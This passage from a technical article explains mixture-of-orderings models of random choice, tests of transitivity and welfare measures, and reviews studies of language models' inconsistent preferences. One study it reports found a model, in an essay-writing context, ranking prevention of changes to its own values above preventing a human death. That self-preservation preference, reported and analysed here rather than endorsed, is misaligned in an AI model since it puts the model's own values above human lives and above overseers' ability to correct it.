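| first adviser | 67% | 67% | 67% | 2.00 | fails | fails |
| second adviser | 90% | 90% | 30% | 2.10 | holds | fails |

The arbitrator who chooses by Pareto dominance and then fairness makes the same cyclic choices every time. The sum is therefore 3, and no mixture of orderings can explain these choices either.

The bound depends on the weights being the same for every menu. Suppose the student offers the alumni center and the library only on Mondays, the library and the coffee shop only on Wednesdays, and the coffee shop and the alumni center only on Fridays. The first adviser then always chooses in a cycle, and the sum is 3, even though her orderings haven't changed.

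### More than five options

With up to five options, a mixture can explain the rates for pairs if and only if every set of three options meets the bound. With six, meeting the bound is not enough. In a simplified version of an example by He and Natenzon, the options are A1, A2, A3, B1, B2 and B3. The person always chooses an A over a B with a different number, and chooses at random from every other pair. No set of three has rates that sum to more than 2, but no mixture can explain the rates.

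But an ordering that puts B1 above A1 must also put A2 above B1 and A1 above B2. It therefore ranks A2 above B2, and by the same reasoning A3 above B3. So no ordering can rank more than one B above the A with the same number. In a mixture of orderings, the rates of B1 over A1, B2 over A2 and B3 over A3 can therefore sum to at most 1, but here they sum to 1.5.

Daniel McFadden and Marcel Richter found a general test for whether choice rates could come from drawing an ordering at random. For any list of choices from pairs, the rates can't sum to more than the largest number of those choices that a single ordering can explain. In the example, six choices have a rate of one and three have a rate of one half. These rates sum to 7.5, but no ordering can explain more than seven of the nine choices, so the example fails the test.

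Larger menus add another restriction, called regularity. Adding an option can't increase the rate at which the person chooses any other option. This rules out the choices of Luce and Raiffa's customer and the attraction effect.

### Why failing strong stochastic transitivity doesn't prove several orderings

He and Natenzon describe an experiment by Tversky and Russo in which prison inmates in Michigan picked the larger of two rectangles. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others of equal area. The inmates picked it 85 percent of the time against the one with a similar shape, but only 67 percent of the time against the one with a different shape. When the two equal rectangles were paired, the inmates chose each half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity would have required the larger rectangle to be picked 85 percent of the time in both comparisons.

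The rectangles have a correct ranking by area, and there is no need to suppose that the inmates had several. Similar shapes are easier to compare, probably because an error in judging one also affects the other and so cancels out. If the errors in Thurstone's model can be correlated, the rate of a over b is

Φ((u(a) − u(b)) / σ(a, b)),

where u is the true value, σ(a, b) is the standard deviation of the difference between the two errors, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. One ranking by area fits all three rates if σ is about 2.4 times as large for the larger rectangle and the differently shaped one as for the two with similar shapes.

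A mixture of orderings fits the same rates, since they sum to 1.68. Because the rates fail the strong condition, we can rule out independent, equally spread noise, but we can't tell from them whether the person has several orderings or one ordering with correlated noise.

A majority cycle is better evidence of several orderings, because normally distributed noise can't produce one, even if it is correlated. In Thurstone's model the better option wins at least half the time. But lopsided noise can produce a majority cycle, as Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out. If the errors in one comparison are usually against the better option and occasionally very strongly in its favour, they can average zero and still make the better option lose most of the time.

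### Retesting Tversky's evidence

Tversky's 1969 experiment used five gambles in which larger prizes had smaller chances of winning. From 18 volunteers, he selected eight who seemed prone to cycles, and each of them chose 20 times from each of the ten pairs. He took violations of weak stochastic transitivity as evidence of intransitive preferences, but the first adviser's choices show that such violations can occur without them.

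Regenwetter and colleagues tested Tversky's data against mixtures. With only 20 choices per pair, someone whose true rates are within the bounds can easily exceed one by chance. They therefore found the mixture closest to the observed rates and calculated how often sampling error alone would produce a gap at least as large. Six of the eight subjects exceeded a bound, but only one did so significantly. Counting violations would have been misleading, because one subject broke six of the 20 inequalities by amounts that chance would match 34 percent of the time.

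They then ran a new experiment with 18 students and no preselection. Each student chose 20 times from every pair in three sets of five gambles, with other gambles in between to make earlier answers harder to remember. At the end, each student played one of their chosen gambles for real.

| Gambles | Students who exceeded a bound | Significant violations |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky's, with prizes in 2007 dollars | 4 of 18 | 1 |
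| equal expected values | 8 of 18 | 1 |
| gift certificates as prizes | 6 of 18 | 0 |

Both significant violations came from the same student. Two out of 54 is fewer than chance alone would produce on average at the 5 percent level. Regenwetter and colleagues report that 23 data sets met every bound exactly, but their detailed results show 36.

In simulations with 1,000 randomly selected sets of rates that no mixture could produce, the test rejected the mixture model 77 percent of the time. But the test would miss some real cycles. For example, someone with a cyclic preference who makes a mistake in a third of their choices has rates that sum to exactly 2, which a mixture could also produce.

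Regenwetter and colleagues also reanalysed 107 data sets that pooled different people's choices, including data from Loomes and colleagues and from Roelofsma and Read, and found significant violations in only four. People who draw a new ordering for each choice could also produce the mostly one-directional cycles that Loomes and colleagues found. With the first adviser's three orderings, three independent draws give the majority cycle with probability (2/3)³, or about 30 percent, and the reverse cycle only about 4 percent of the time. Waite's gray jays are harder to explain, since four of the 12 birds significantly violated the bounds.

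### Replies to the study

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, objects that choice rates for separate pairs don't show which choices were made together. Suppose someone chooses from all three pairs in each of 100 rounds. In 66 rounds they choose a over b, b over c and c over a, and in the other 34 they make the reverse choices. The choices in every round form a cycle, but the three rates sum to 1.98, which is below the limit of 2, so the data pass the test.

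He also objects that the test treats repeated choices as independent. In the data for Tversky's gambles, 15 of the 18 students gave more similar answers in rounds that were closer together. If choices were independent, a majority that large would occur less than once in 200 experiments. In *Reply*, Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) responded with a standard test that counts how often a person switches between consecutive choices from the same pair. It rejected independence in only about 3 percent of 540 cases.

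That test is unlikely to detect gradual change. If someone's chance of choosing one option rose steadily from 30 to 70 percent over 20 choices, the expected number of switches would fall only from 9.5 to about 9, well within sampling error. But gradual change doesn't refute the mixture model, because an average of several mixtures is itself a mixture, though it does make the significance levels less reliable.

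Birnbaum prefers a model in which people have fixed preferences within each round and make random errors. But he agrees that the evidence for intransitive preferences is weak, and thinks the most common pattern in the new data is one ordering with errors. Regenwetter and colleagues' results don't contradict this, because with five options, rates that satisfy strong stochastic transitivity always meet the bounds. A good fit to a mixture is therefore not evidence that someone has more than one ordering.

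Birnbaum singles out one student who chose c over b 80 percent of the time, d over c 85 percent, e over d 90 percent and b over e 80 percent. In a mixture of orderings, four rates around a cycle can sum to at most 3, but these sum to 3.35. The student made all four choices in 12 of the 20 rounds, which would happen less than 1 percent of the time even under the most favourable mixture with independent choices. Birnbaum notes that such a pattern could have appeared in any of five sets of four gambles, so it may still be due to chance. This student's violation was not significant in the test of all five gambles together.

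A sum above 2 does not prove a cyclic preference either. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe someone who always ranks x above y above z but makes mistakes when choosing. If this person chooses x over y 95 percent of the time, y over z 95 percent, and z over x 25 percent, the sum is 2.15. No mixture of orderings can produce these rates, but a single ordering can if the error rate differs between pairs.

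Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use response times to distinguish cyclic preferences from mixtures and from errors. People usually decide faster when they strongly prefer one option. The method infers that someone prefers x to y if, for every time limit, the person chooses x within the limit at least as often as y.

The first adviser shows why a mixture of orderings wouldn't be mistaken for a cycle. She chooses the alumni center over the library on Mondays and Fridays, when the two are next to each other in her ranking. She chooses the library on Wednesdays, when it is nearest and the alumni center is farthest. If she decides faster when two places are further apart in her ranking, her fastest choices favour the library. The method then doesn't infer that she prefers the alumni center, even though she chooses it twice as often.

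Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied this method to two existing data sets on gambles and found a substantial number of cycles that passed. In a simpler check, they looked at cycles in people's majority choices. The person made every choice faster than their own median response time in 54 percent of these cycles in one data set and 90 percent in the other. This is the best evidence here for preferences that no mixture can represent, but it assumes that speed depends on strength of preference in the same way for both options in a pair. *Transitive in our preferences, but transitive in different ways* (Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober, 2014) attributes much of the wider disagreement about transitivity to different models of why choices vary.

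### Recovering the orderings and their weights

Even if a mixture is the right model, the choices may not reveal which one. Suppose someone always prefers a city flat to a suburban one, and there is one large flat and one cheap flat in each area. Two mixtures give the same rates on every menu:

- Half the time the person prefers the large flat in both areas, and half the time the cheap flat in both.
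- Half the time the person prefers the large city flat and the cheap suburban flat, and half the time the cheap city flat and the large suburban flat.

No single choice shows how the preferences in the two areas are linked, as with the partners who both preferred city flats. One change of attitude towards money could explain the first mixture, but not the second. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) credits Peter Fishburn with showing in 1998 that mixtures are generally not unique.

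One remedy is to allow only two orderings, as Manzini and Mariotti (2016) do in *Dual Random Utility Maximisation*. If one ordering has weight 0.6 and the other 0.4, every option on every menu must have a rate of 0, 0.4, 0.6 or 1. Manzini and Mariotti show that, apart from special cases, two orderings can explain the rates if and only if the rates satisfy regularity and two further conditions:

- **Constant Expansion:** if someone chooses x at the same rate from two menus, they also choose it at that rate from the combined menu.
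- **Negative Expansion:** if someone chooses x at different rates from two menus, both below 1, they never choose it from the combined menu.

For example, suppose someone draws one ordering 60 percent of the time and another 40 percent. Only the first ordering puts x at the top of one menu, and only the second puts x at the top of another, so the person chooses x 60 percent of the time from the first menu and 40 percent from the second. When the two menus are combined, each ordering ranks something else above x, so the person never chooses it.

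Unequal weights also make it possible to distinguish the two mixtures in the example with the flats. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, someone whose preferences change together takes the large flat at the same rate in both areas. If the preferences change in opposite directions, the rate is 60 percent in one area and 40 percent in the other. With equal weights, the two mixtures still can't be told apart.

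Jose Apesteguia, Miguel Ballester and Jay Lu studied a restriction in 2017 called single crossing, which can be used with equal weights and more than two orderings. The analyst arranges the possible orderings in a line, for example from least to most concerned about price. Along the line, each pair of options may change places only once, with the cheaper one overtaking the other. The rate for a pair then equals the total weight of the orderings on one side of that change, and comparing the rates for different pairs gives the weight of each ordering. In the example of the flats, single crossing rules out the second mixture, because the large flat overtakes the cheap one in one area and the cheap one overtakes the large one in the other. *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2018) notes that two standard families of preferences over gambles, each with a single parameter for risk aversion,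 satisfy single crossing.

These methods all require the weights to stay the same across menus. Manzini and Mariotti's published version of their model, *Dual random utility maximisation* (2018), lets the weights of the two orderings depend on the menu, which allows the model to explain the attraction effect. But if nothing restricts how the weights change, an ordering and its reverse can again explain any choices from pairs.

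## Language models: noise or several orderings?

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, because software picks each word at random, using probabilities the model computes. Researchers can ask about the same pair of options hundreds of times, starting a new conversation each time so that the model has no memory of its earlier answers. Birnbaum's worry that a person's repeated choices may not be independent then doesn't apply.

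### One noisy utility function

The usual explanation of the variation is a single utility function plus noise. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. In their version of Thurstone's model, the utility of each outcome x varies around a mean μ(x) with its own standard deviation σ(x), independently of the other outcomes. The rate at which the model chooses x over y is then

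Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))).

The means put all the outcomes in one ordering, and larger models fit this description better. For the largest, fewer than 1 percent of random triples formed a cycle, compared with 25 percent if each choice were made by coin toss. However, random triples from such a varied list probably contain few close comparisons. *Incoherent Values?* looks for cycles in which a model chooses a slightly improved A over A, A over B, and B over the improved A. It concludes that models are not yet fully coherent.

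Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted the same kind of utility function to seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes were policies, or numbers of lives saved among followers of different religions, people of different nationalities, or animals of different species. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 94.4 percent, and never below 88.9 percent.

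A single ranking can predict choices with high accuracy even when the chooser has several orderings. Savage's child, who hesitates between a bicycle and a pony, has two orderings, but a single ranking that puts the bicycle with a bell first, the plain bicycle second and the pony third predicts the child's more frequent choice from every pair.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested twelve models on investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a level of risk. The models' majority choices were transitive in nearly every case. But moving a portfolio within the menu could change its appeal, and so could adding a third portfolio with a lower return and higher risk than the other two.

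Buchanan and Foster count any change in the odds between the two original portfolios as a violation of IIA, even if the more frequent choice stays the same. This is stricter than the definition for choice functions. Suppose a model takes portfolio A over B 60 percent of the time, and 70 percent of the time when a third portfolio that it never chooses is also available. Neither a mixture of orderings with fixed weights nor a fixed utility with independent noise allows an added option to increase the rate for A. So some of the variation depends on the prompt, although Buchanan and Foster report that it seldom changes which portfolio a model prefers unless the two are nearly tied.

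### Several orderings in seven open-weight models

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that the inconsistencies come from a mixture of orderings. They tested seven models whose weights are public, with 7 to 35 billion parameters, on four tasks:

- which of two jokes is funnier
- which of two people a runaway car should hit, using dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a large online survey
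- which of two US cities has more people
- which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life

Each task had 50 items, which make 1,225 pairs. Every pair appeared under four wordings of the instructions, two of which gave the model a role, such as a professional comedian. Each pair also appeared in both orders, with random letters labelling the two options.

Chawla and colleagues first tested strong stochastic transitivity, which a single ordering with independent, equally spread noise always satisfies. For every set of three items, they measured how far the choice rates fell short of the condition, then averaged the shortfalls. To estimate how much shortfall sampling error alone would produce, they fitted a curve in which a pair's choice rate depends only on the gap between the two items' average win rates, and simulated 1,000 data sets from it.

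The real shortfalls were significantly larger in nearly every case. This was still true when Chawla and colleagues looked at each combination of wording and order separately. The typical excess ranged from almost nothing, for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, to about 9 percentage points, for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B picked a male athlete to sacrifice rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

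They then fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. In this model, component k has weight π_k and gives each item i a score θ_ik. For each choice, the language model draws a component. With probability α_k it then ignores the scores and tosses a coin, and otherwise it chooses by the Bradley–Terry rule. The rate at which it chooses i over j is

p_ij = Σ_k π_k [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + e^(θ_jk − θ_ik))].

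So each component is an ordering with its own noise. Chawla and colleagues allowed up to five components, with a prior that favours fewer. They summarize the result as an effective number of orderings, exp(−Σ π_k log π_k), which equals 1 if one component has all the weight and 5 if five components share it equally. Human answers to the moral dilemmas needed three components with weights of 59, 26 and 15 percent, which is 2.57 effective orderings.

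| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |

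The asterisks mark four fits in which the estimation procedure did not settle down properly.

Some of the components are easy to interpret. On the moral dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B has one ordering, which protects children and pregnant women and sacrifices executives and criminals. The largest human component is similar, while the second protects doctors and executives instead. But the human data pool many people's answers, so the human components may correspond to different types of people, like the types of milk buyers in the Danish data. Gemma 3 12B's two components match neither human pattern.

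To check whether the extra orderings were just overfitting, Chawla and colleagues left out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted their choice rates from the rest. In most cases, the mixture did at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model. The gains were largest for the moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and city populations. Yet nine of the 14 fits on those last two tasks have more than 1.5 effective orderings, so many of the extra orderings add little to the predictions.

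### Other explanations of the same results

If a mixture represented competing values, factual questions should need only one ordering. But four of the seven models have more than two effective orderings for city populations. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. In DeepSeek-R1 14B's largest component, Denver ranks 41st of the 50 cities, while in two others, with a combined weight of 41 percent, it ranks third. (It is actually the 19th largest city in the country.)

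Suppose a language model's estimates of the sizes of New York and Chicago are steady, but its estimate of Denver's size varies a lot. Mazeika and colleagues' model can explain this case with one ordering by giving Denver a large standard deviation.

| City | Mean μ | Variance σ² |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 2 | 0.5 |
| Chicago | 1 | 0.5 |
| Denver | 0 | 15.5 |

The formula then gives New York over Chicago 84 percent of the time, Chicago over Denver 60 percent, and New York over Denver 69 percent. Strong stochastic transitivity would require at least 84 percent for New York over Denver. Chawla and colleagues state that all random utility models, including Thurstone's, satisfy this condition, but that is true only if the noise is independent and equally spread. Their test therefore doesn't reject the model that Mazeika and colleagues used. Chawla and colleagues do acknowledge that they can't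 distinguish several orderings from correlated noise.

The test and the mixture also give different results about which models have several orderings. A single component can't violate strong stochastic transitivity, yet Gemma 4 31B's choices violate it on all four tasks. The excess shortfall is about 3 percentage points for the moral dilemmas and half-lives, where the mixture has one ordering, and only 1 point for the jokes, where it has three. The correlation between the excess shortfall and the number of orderings is only about 0.3 across the 27 combinations of model and task for which Chawla and colleagues list both. Something other than a mixture must be causing at least some of the violations.

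One possible explanation is the letters that labelled the options. According to the published algorithm, the researchers drew two letters for each pair and used them in all of that pair's prompts. If a model favours some letters, that preference would shift the pair's choice rate in the same direction under every wording and both orders, and the simulated data sets would not include this effect. Chawla and colleagues describe a check for this but did not run it. However, a preference for randomly assigned letters can't explain the better predictions for pairs left out of the fit, so the mixture is probably capturing some real structure.

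The highest counts in the table are also doubtful. DeepSeek-R1 14B's 4.89 and OLMo 3 7B's 4.86 are close to the maximum of five, so the five components have almost equal weights. When Chawla and colleagues simulated data from known mixtures, they recovered small numbers of components well, but with five, the scores of the minor components were less accurate and the noise estimates were too low. Recovery also failed when the components were similar or when most choices were coin tosses. These two models may have five orderings, more than five, or a kind of noise that the mixture fits by using every available component.

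Even a perfect fit would not show that a model draws an ordering at random before it answers. When a model answers immediately with a single letter, the prompt fixes its probabilities for the possible letters, and chance enters only when the software picks one, so there is no earlier random step in which the model could draw an ordering. A model that reasons in writing first could have such a step, because its first few randomly chosen words could commit it to one point of view. But Qwen 2.5 14B, which is not a reasoning model, has 4.48 effective orderings for half-lives. Chawla and colleagues say they mean only that models behave as if they had several orderings.

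### Testing whether any mixture fits

A mixture of Bradley–Terry models is also a mixture of orderings, so the choice rates around any cycle of three can sum to at most 2. Chawla and colleagues don't report whether their data meet this bound. If GPT-OSS 20B made each of the three choices about the athlete, the executive and the old woman more than two thirds of the time, no mixture could explain those rates.

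Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, ran such a test on five other models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) had earlier tested the transitivity of AI choices in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*. In the 2026 study, each model judged which of two acts was morally worse. The acts came in six sets of seven, and each act in a set broke a different moral principle, for example by throwing rocks at cows or copying a classmate's answers. Each model saw every pair within a set in both orders, so the five models produced 60 sets of choice rates, one for each model, set and order.

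Wasson and colleagues read the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2" directly from the models, so there is no sampling error. With seven acts, the bound of 2 is necessary but not sufficient. They therefore listed all 5,040 orderings of the acts and searched by computer for weights that reproduce the 21 rates exactly, apart from rounding.

They report that a single ordering matches the majority choices in 36 of the 60 sets, and that some mixture fits 13. Their detailed results show how the two tests overlap:

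| Majority choices | Some mixture fits | No mixture fits |
|---|---|---|
| follow one ordering | 13 | 23 |
| contain a cycle | 0 | 24 |

In every set that a mixture can explain, the majority choices also follow one ordering. So none of the 60 sets resembles the case of the adviser, who has a coherent ordering every day but whose majority choices form a cycle.

The 23 sets in the top right are weaker evidence against single orderings than against mixtures. As in Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' example, one ordering can exceed the bound of 2 if its error rate differs between pairs, even when errors are rare. If a model judges a worse than b and b worse than c 99 percent of the time each, and a worse than c 95 percent of the time, the sum is 2.03. Several of GPT-5.2's sets are probably like this, because it followed one ordering at least 90 percent of the time on every pair in six of its 12 sets.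 No other model did so in more than one set.

The 24 sets in the bottom right need another explanation, such as lopsided noise or truly cyclic choices. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) developed a model of cyclic choices to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. Its score for one answer against another is the difference between their ratings plus a term specific to that pair, which allows preferences to form cycles. The model predicted preferences slightly better than ratings alone. Chawla and colleagues compared their mixture only with single-ordering models, so nobody knows whether a cyclic term would predict their data equally well.

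Wasson and colleagues also found that averaging can make a mixture appear to fit. When they averaged each model's 12 sets, the results for four of the five models fitted both a single ordering and a mixture. Gemini was one of the four, although no mixture fitted any of its 12 sets separately. A model could, for example, always choose in a cycle when the options come in one order and in the opposite cycle when they come in the other. Its choice rates around the cycle would sum to 3 in one order and 0 in the other, so no mixture would fit either set. But the averaged rates would all be 50 percent and sum to 1.5, which a mixture can fit.

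Chawla and colleagues combined eight conditions before fitting their mixture, but kept them separate for some tests of strong stochastic transitivity. Mazeika and colleagues also combined both presentation orders. A model that always picks whichever outcome comes first will pick each outcome 50 percent of the time across the two orders, so it looks indifferent.

### Orderings that depend on the context

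Chawla and colleagues' mixture model draws its components at random. It doesn't specify which component applies when the instructions mention a comedian, or when the athlete comes before the executive. If a language model has one ordering for each context, the mixture leaves out the most useful fact about it, which is that the context predicts the ordering.

Wasson and colleagues' data show that even presentation order can act as a frame. For 14 of the 30 combinations of model and set, the majority choices follow an ordering whichever act comes first, but in 12 of those 14 the ordering changes when the acts are swapped. Grok's ordering for one set almost reversed, and running over a squirrel on purpose went from the worst of the seven acts to the second least bad. These models answered without reasoning first, which may have made them more sensitive to position.

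In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) made a more meaningful change by varying the task for which the model chooses. They asked five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, to choose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or with no task. The models could reason briefly in that context before answering.

In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as having cooler people or being more democratic. Two contexts produced significantly different choices in 37 percent of comparisons. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rate was also 37 percent, compared with 10 percent for rewording the prompt and 5 percent for changing the amount of randomness. All five models shifted towards countries of the Global South in the vlog context and towards those of the Global North when there was no task. A mixture of orderings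 with fixed weights doesn't predict such shifts.

In another experiment, Trhlik and colleagues fitted a separate utility function for each context to choices among 50 outcomes. The broad ordering hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 61 percent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to its own values above preventing one human death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a vlog and for none in the other contexts. This looks more like one ordering in which comparisons between similarly valued outcomes depend on the context than like five unrelated orderings.

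It also isn't clear that a writing task counts as a frame in Salant and Rubinstein's sense. A frame must be irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options, but a country that suits a vlog may not suit a news article. Trhlik and colleagues say they can't separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its prediction of what the user expects. Because they offered only pairs of options, they also couldn't test whether choices within each context satisfy IIA.

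Other researchers have varied the character that a model plays. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) fits utility functions to choices between tasks and finds that preferences depend on the persona, although some information about them carries over from one persona to another. The study also looks for an internal representation of how favourable an option is in the current context. Strengthening this representation while the model plays an evil character makes the model more evil. So the different orderings may share some internal mechanisms.

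*Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) suggests that a context activates one of several competing principles. Gu and colleagues first asked models general questions to find out which principle each favoured, then gave them concrete choices. The probability of following a given principle changed by 0.37 on average for GPT-4.1 and by 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. However, many of their comparisons change more than the context. One general question is whether people care more about looks than money when they choose a partner, and the concrete version is which of two women a man named Peter likes. A model could answer the two questions differently without having two orderings.

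A preference can also fail to carry over to a different kind of task. Zhou and Ackerman told models that if their essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. The model had ranked that outcome either high or low. Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Adding a direct appeal to try hard produced the preferred version 77 percent of the time, so the models were able to do better work. The utility functions predicted 94.4 percent of choices between outcomes, but the preferences they described had no detectable effect on how well the models wrote.

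### An experiment to separate the explanations

None of these studies compares noise, random switching and frame-bound orderings as explanations of the same choices. An experiment could do so by varying the frame and checking whether choices about different subjects are correlated.

Suppose a model has to recommend one of two health projects, a safe one that is certain to help 100 people or a bold one with a 40 percent chance of helping 300. It also has to choose between a safe and a bold education project. In 60 percent of the prompts the recommendation is for a news article, and in the rest it is for a vlog. Overall, the model recommends the safe project 60 percent of the time in both fields.

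Before the model sees any projects, it writes a paragraph about how it will approach the decision. The researchers copy this opening into two separate conversations and ask about health in one and education in the other. The model never sees its first answer when giving the second, so it can't copy it. For comparison, the researchers also ask the two questions after openings that the model wrote independently for the same frame.

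In their simplest forms, the three explanations predict:

| Result | Noise around one ordering | Random switching | Frame-bound orderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe project in the news frame | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| safe project in the vlog frame | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| safe project overall, if only 40% of prompts are news | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| same kind of project in both fields, shared opening | 52% | 100% | 100% |
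| same kind of project in both fields, separate openings | 52% | 52% | 100% |

The 52 percent is the chance that two independent answers agree, 0.6² + 0.4². Under random switching, the opening determines whether the model is cautious or bold, so answers with the same opening agree. The opening makes no difference under frame-bound orderings once we know the frame.

The third row is a simple check on any fitted mixture. If the mixture's components are really orderings tied to particular frames, changing the share of prompts that use each frame will change the components' weights.

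With 400 prompts in each frame, a rate of 60 percent has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so the experiment could easily detect differences this large. The researchers should choose the frames in advance, use several wordings of each, and show the projects in every order. A difference between frames counts as an effect of the frame only if it is clearly larger than the differences between wordings of the same frame.

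More projects would allow stricter tests. Five projects in one field make 26 menus of two or more. If orderings are frame-bound, one ordering per frame should explain the choices from all 26 menus. Under random switching, for any three projects A, B and C, the rates of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A should add up to at most 2. With five projects, any pair rates that pass this test can be produced by switching among orderings. Random switching also implies that adding a project to a menu should never increase the rate at which another is chosen. If the choices are noise around one ordering, the project chosen more often in each pair should be the same in every frame.

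Real models may fall between these cases. A model that recommends the safe project 80 percent of the time in news articles and 30 percent in vlogs might be switching between orderings at random, with probabilities that depend on the frame. Researchers could then compare how well each explanation predicts choices under new wordings and from new menus.

If a model draws a new ordering for each answer after the shared opening, its answers in the two fields will agree only 52 percent of the time, as they do under noise. Choices alone still can't distinguish a mixture of orderings from noise in that case, because correlated noise can produce the same rates as any mixture.

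Chawla and colleagues could run part of this test on the data they already have by fitting one set of orderings to all eight conditions and letting the weights differ by condition. If the weights change when the instructions mention a comedian, or when the two jokes trade places, the orderings are at least partly tied to frames that the researchers can observe.

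## What several orderings say about what the chooser wants

An analyst who has found two orderings that together explain someone's choices still doesn't know which options would be better for that person, because the orderings disagree. A cautious analyst could trust only the comparisons on which both agree, but those comparisons depend on which two orderings the analyst happened to find.

The arbitrator applies the Pareto criterion and then fairness. When offered two options at a time, the arbitrator chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a, but chooses b when offered all three. Exactly four pairs of orderings can explain these choices if the arbitrator switches between the two orderings from menu to menu.

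| Orderings, from best to worst | Comparisons on which both agree |
|---|---|
| b, c, a and a, b, c | b over c |
| b, c, a and c, a, b | c over a |
| b, c, a and a, c, b | none |
| b, a, c and c, a, b | none |

Economists have proposed several other ways to judge a person's welfare from inconsistent choices. They disagree mainly about whether the analyst must first work out how the person chose.

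### Ranking by what the person never chooses

Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, rank x above y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the other options or the frame. The arbitrator never chooses c when b is available, so b ranks above c, and never chooses a when c is available, so c ranks above a. But the arbitrator chooses a from {a, b} and b from the full menu, so neither a nor b ranks above the other.

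Option b ranks above c, and c ranks above a, but a and b are unranked, so the relation is not transitive. The two unranked options aren't equally good either, because a would then have to be better than c. A planner who replaces a with c, and then c with b, makes two improvements but can't conclude that b is better than a.

The planner's ranking can't contain a cycle, however. Suppose each item in some group ranked above the next, and the last above the first. The person must choose something from the menu of exactly those items, but the item ranked just above the chosen one is also on the menu, which contradicts the definition. This argument needs a choice from that menu. An observer who had seen only the arbitrator's choices from pairs would get a cycle.

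Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any relation that ranks more pairs than theirs must sometimes rank another item on the menu above the one the person chose. If a relation never does this and ranks x above y, the person never chose y when x was available, so Bernheim and Rangel's relation ranks x above y too.

When each frame has its own ordering and the observer sees every menu in every frame, the relation inferred from the choices ranks one option above another exactly when all the orderings do. It ranks no option above another for the canteen customer whose ordering reverses when the music gets loud, because the two orderings disagree on every pair.

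### The closest single ordering

Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, instead look for the single ordering closest to the choices. For each choice, they count the items on the menu that an ordering ranks above the chosen one. These are the items that would have to swap places with it to make the choice optimal. They weight each count by how often that choice occurs in the data and select the ordering with the smallest total.

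If the arbitrator faces each menu once, the counts are:

| Ordering | a from {a, b} | b from {b, c} | c from {a, c} | b from all three | Total swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b, c, a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a, b, c | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| b, a, c | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| c, a, b | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| c, b, a | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| a, c, b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The method selects b, c, a and treats the choice of a over b as a mistake.

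Now suppose the arbitrator decides twelve cases: five with the menu {a, b}, five with {b, c}, and one each with {a, c} and the full menu. The ordering b, c, a then needs five swaps, while a, b, c needs only two. The method therefore puts a first instead of last, although the arbitrator has followed the same procedure. The ordering a, b, c needs fewer swaps than b, c, a whenever {a, b} comes up more often than {a, c} and the full menu combined.

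Apesteguia and Ballester use the same pattern of choices to show that their method can contradict Bernheim and Rangel's. Bernheim and Rangel's method ranks c above a however often each menu occurs. If the choices come from one ordering with errors, it makes sense to give more weight to choices seen more often. But the arbitrator's choices contain no errors, so the frequencies depend only on which cases came up.

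Apesteguia and Ballester prove that their method finds the person's true ordering if, for any two items, the person chooses the better one more often than the worse one across all the menus that contain both. Any wrong ordering has two neighbouring items in the wrong order. Exchanging them changes the count only on menus that contain both, and because the person chooses the better item more often from those menus, the exchange removes more swaps than it adds. Repeating this step leads to the true ordering.

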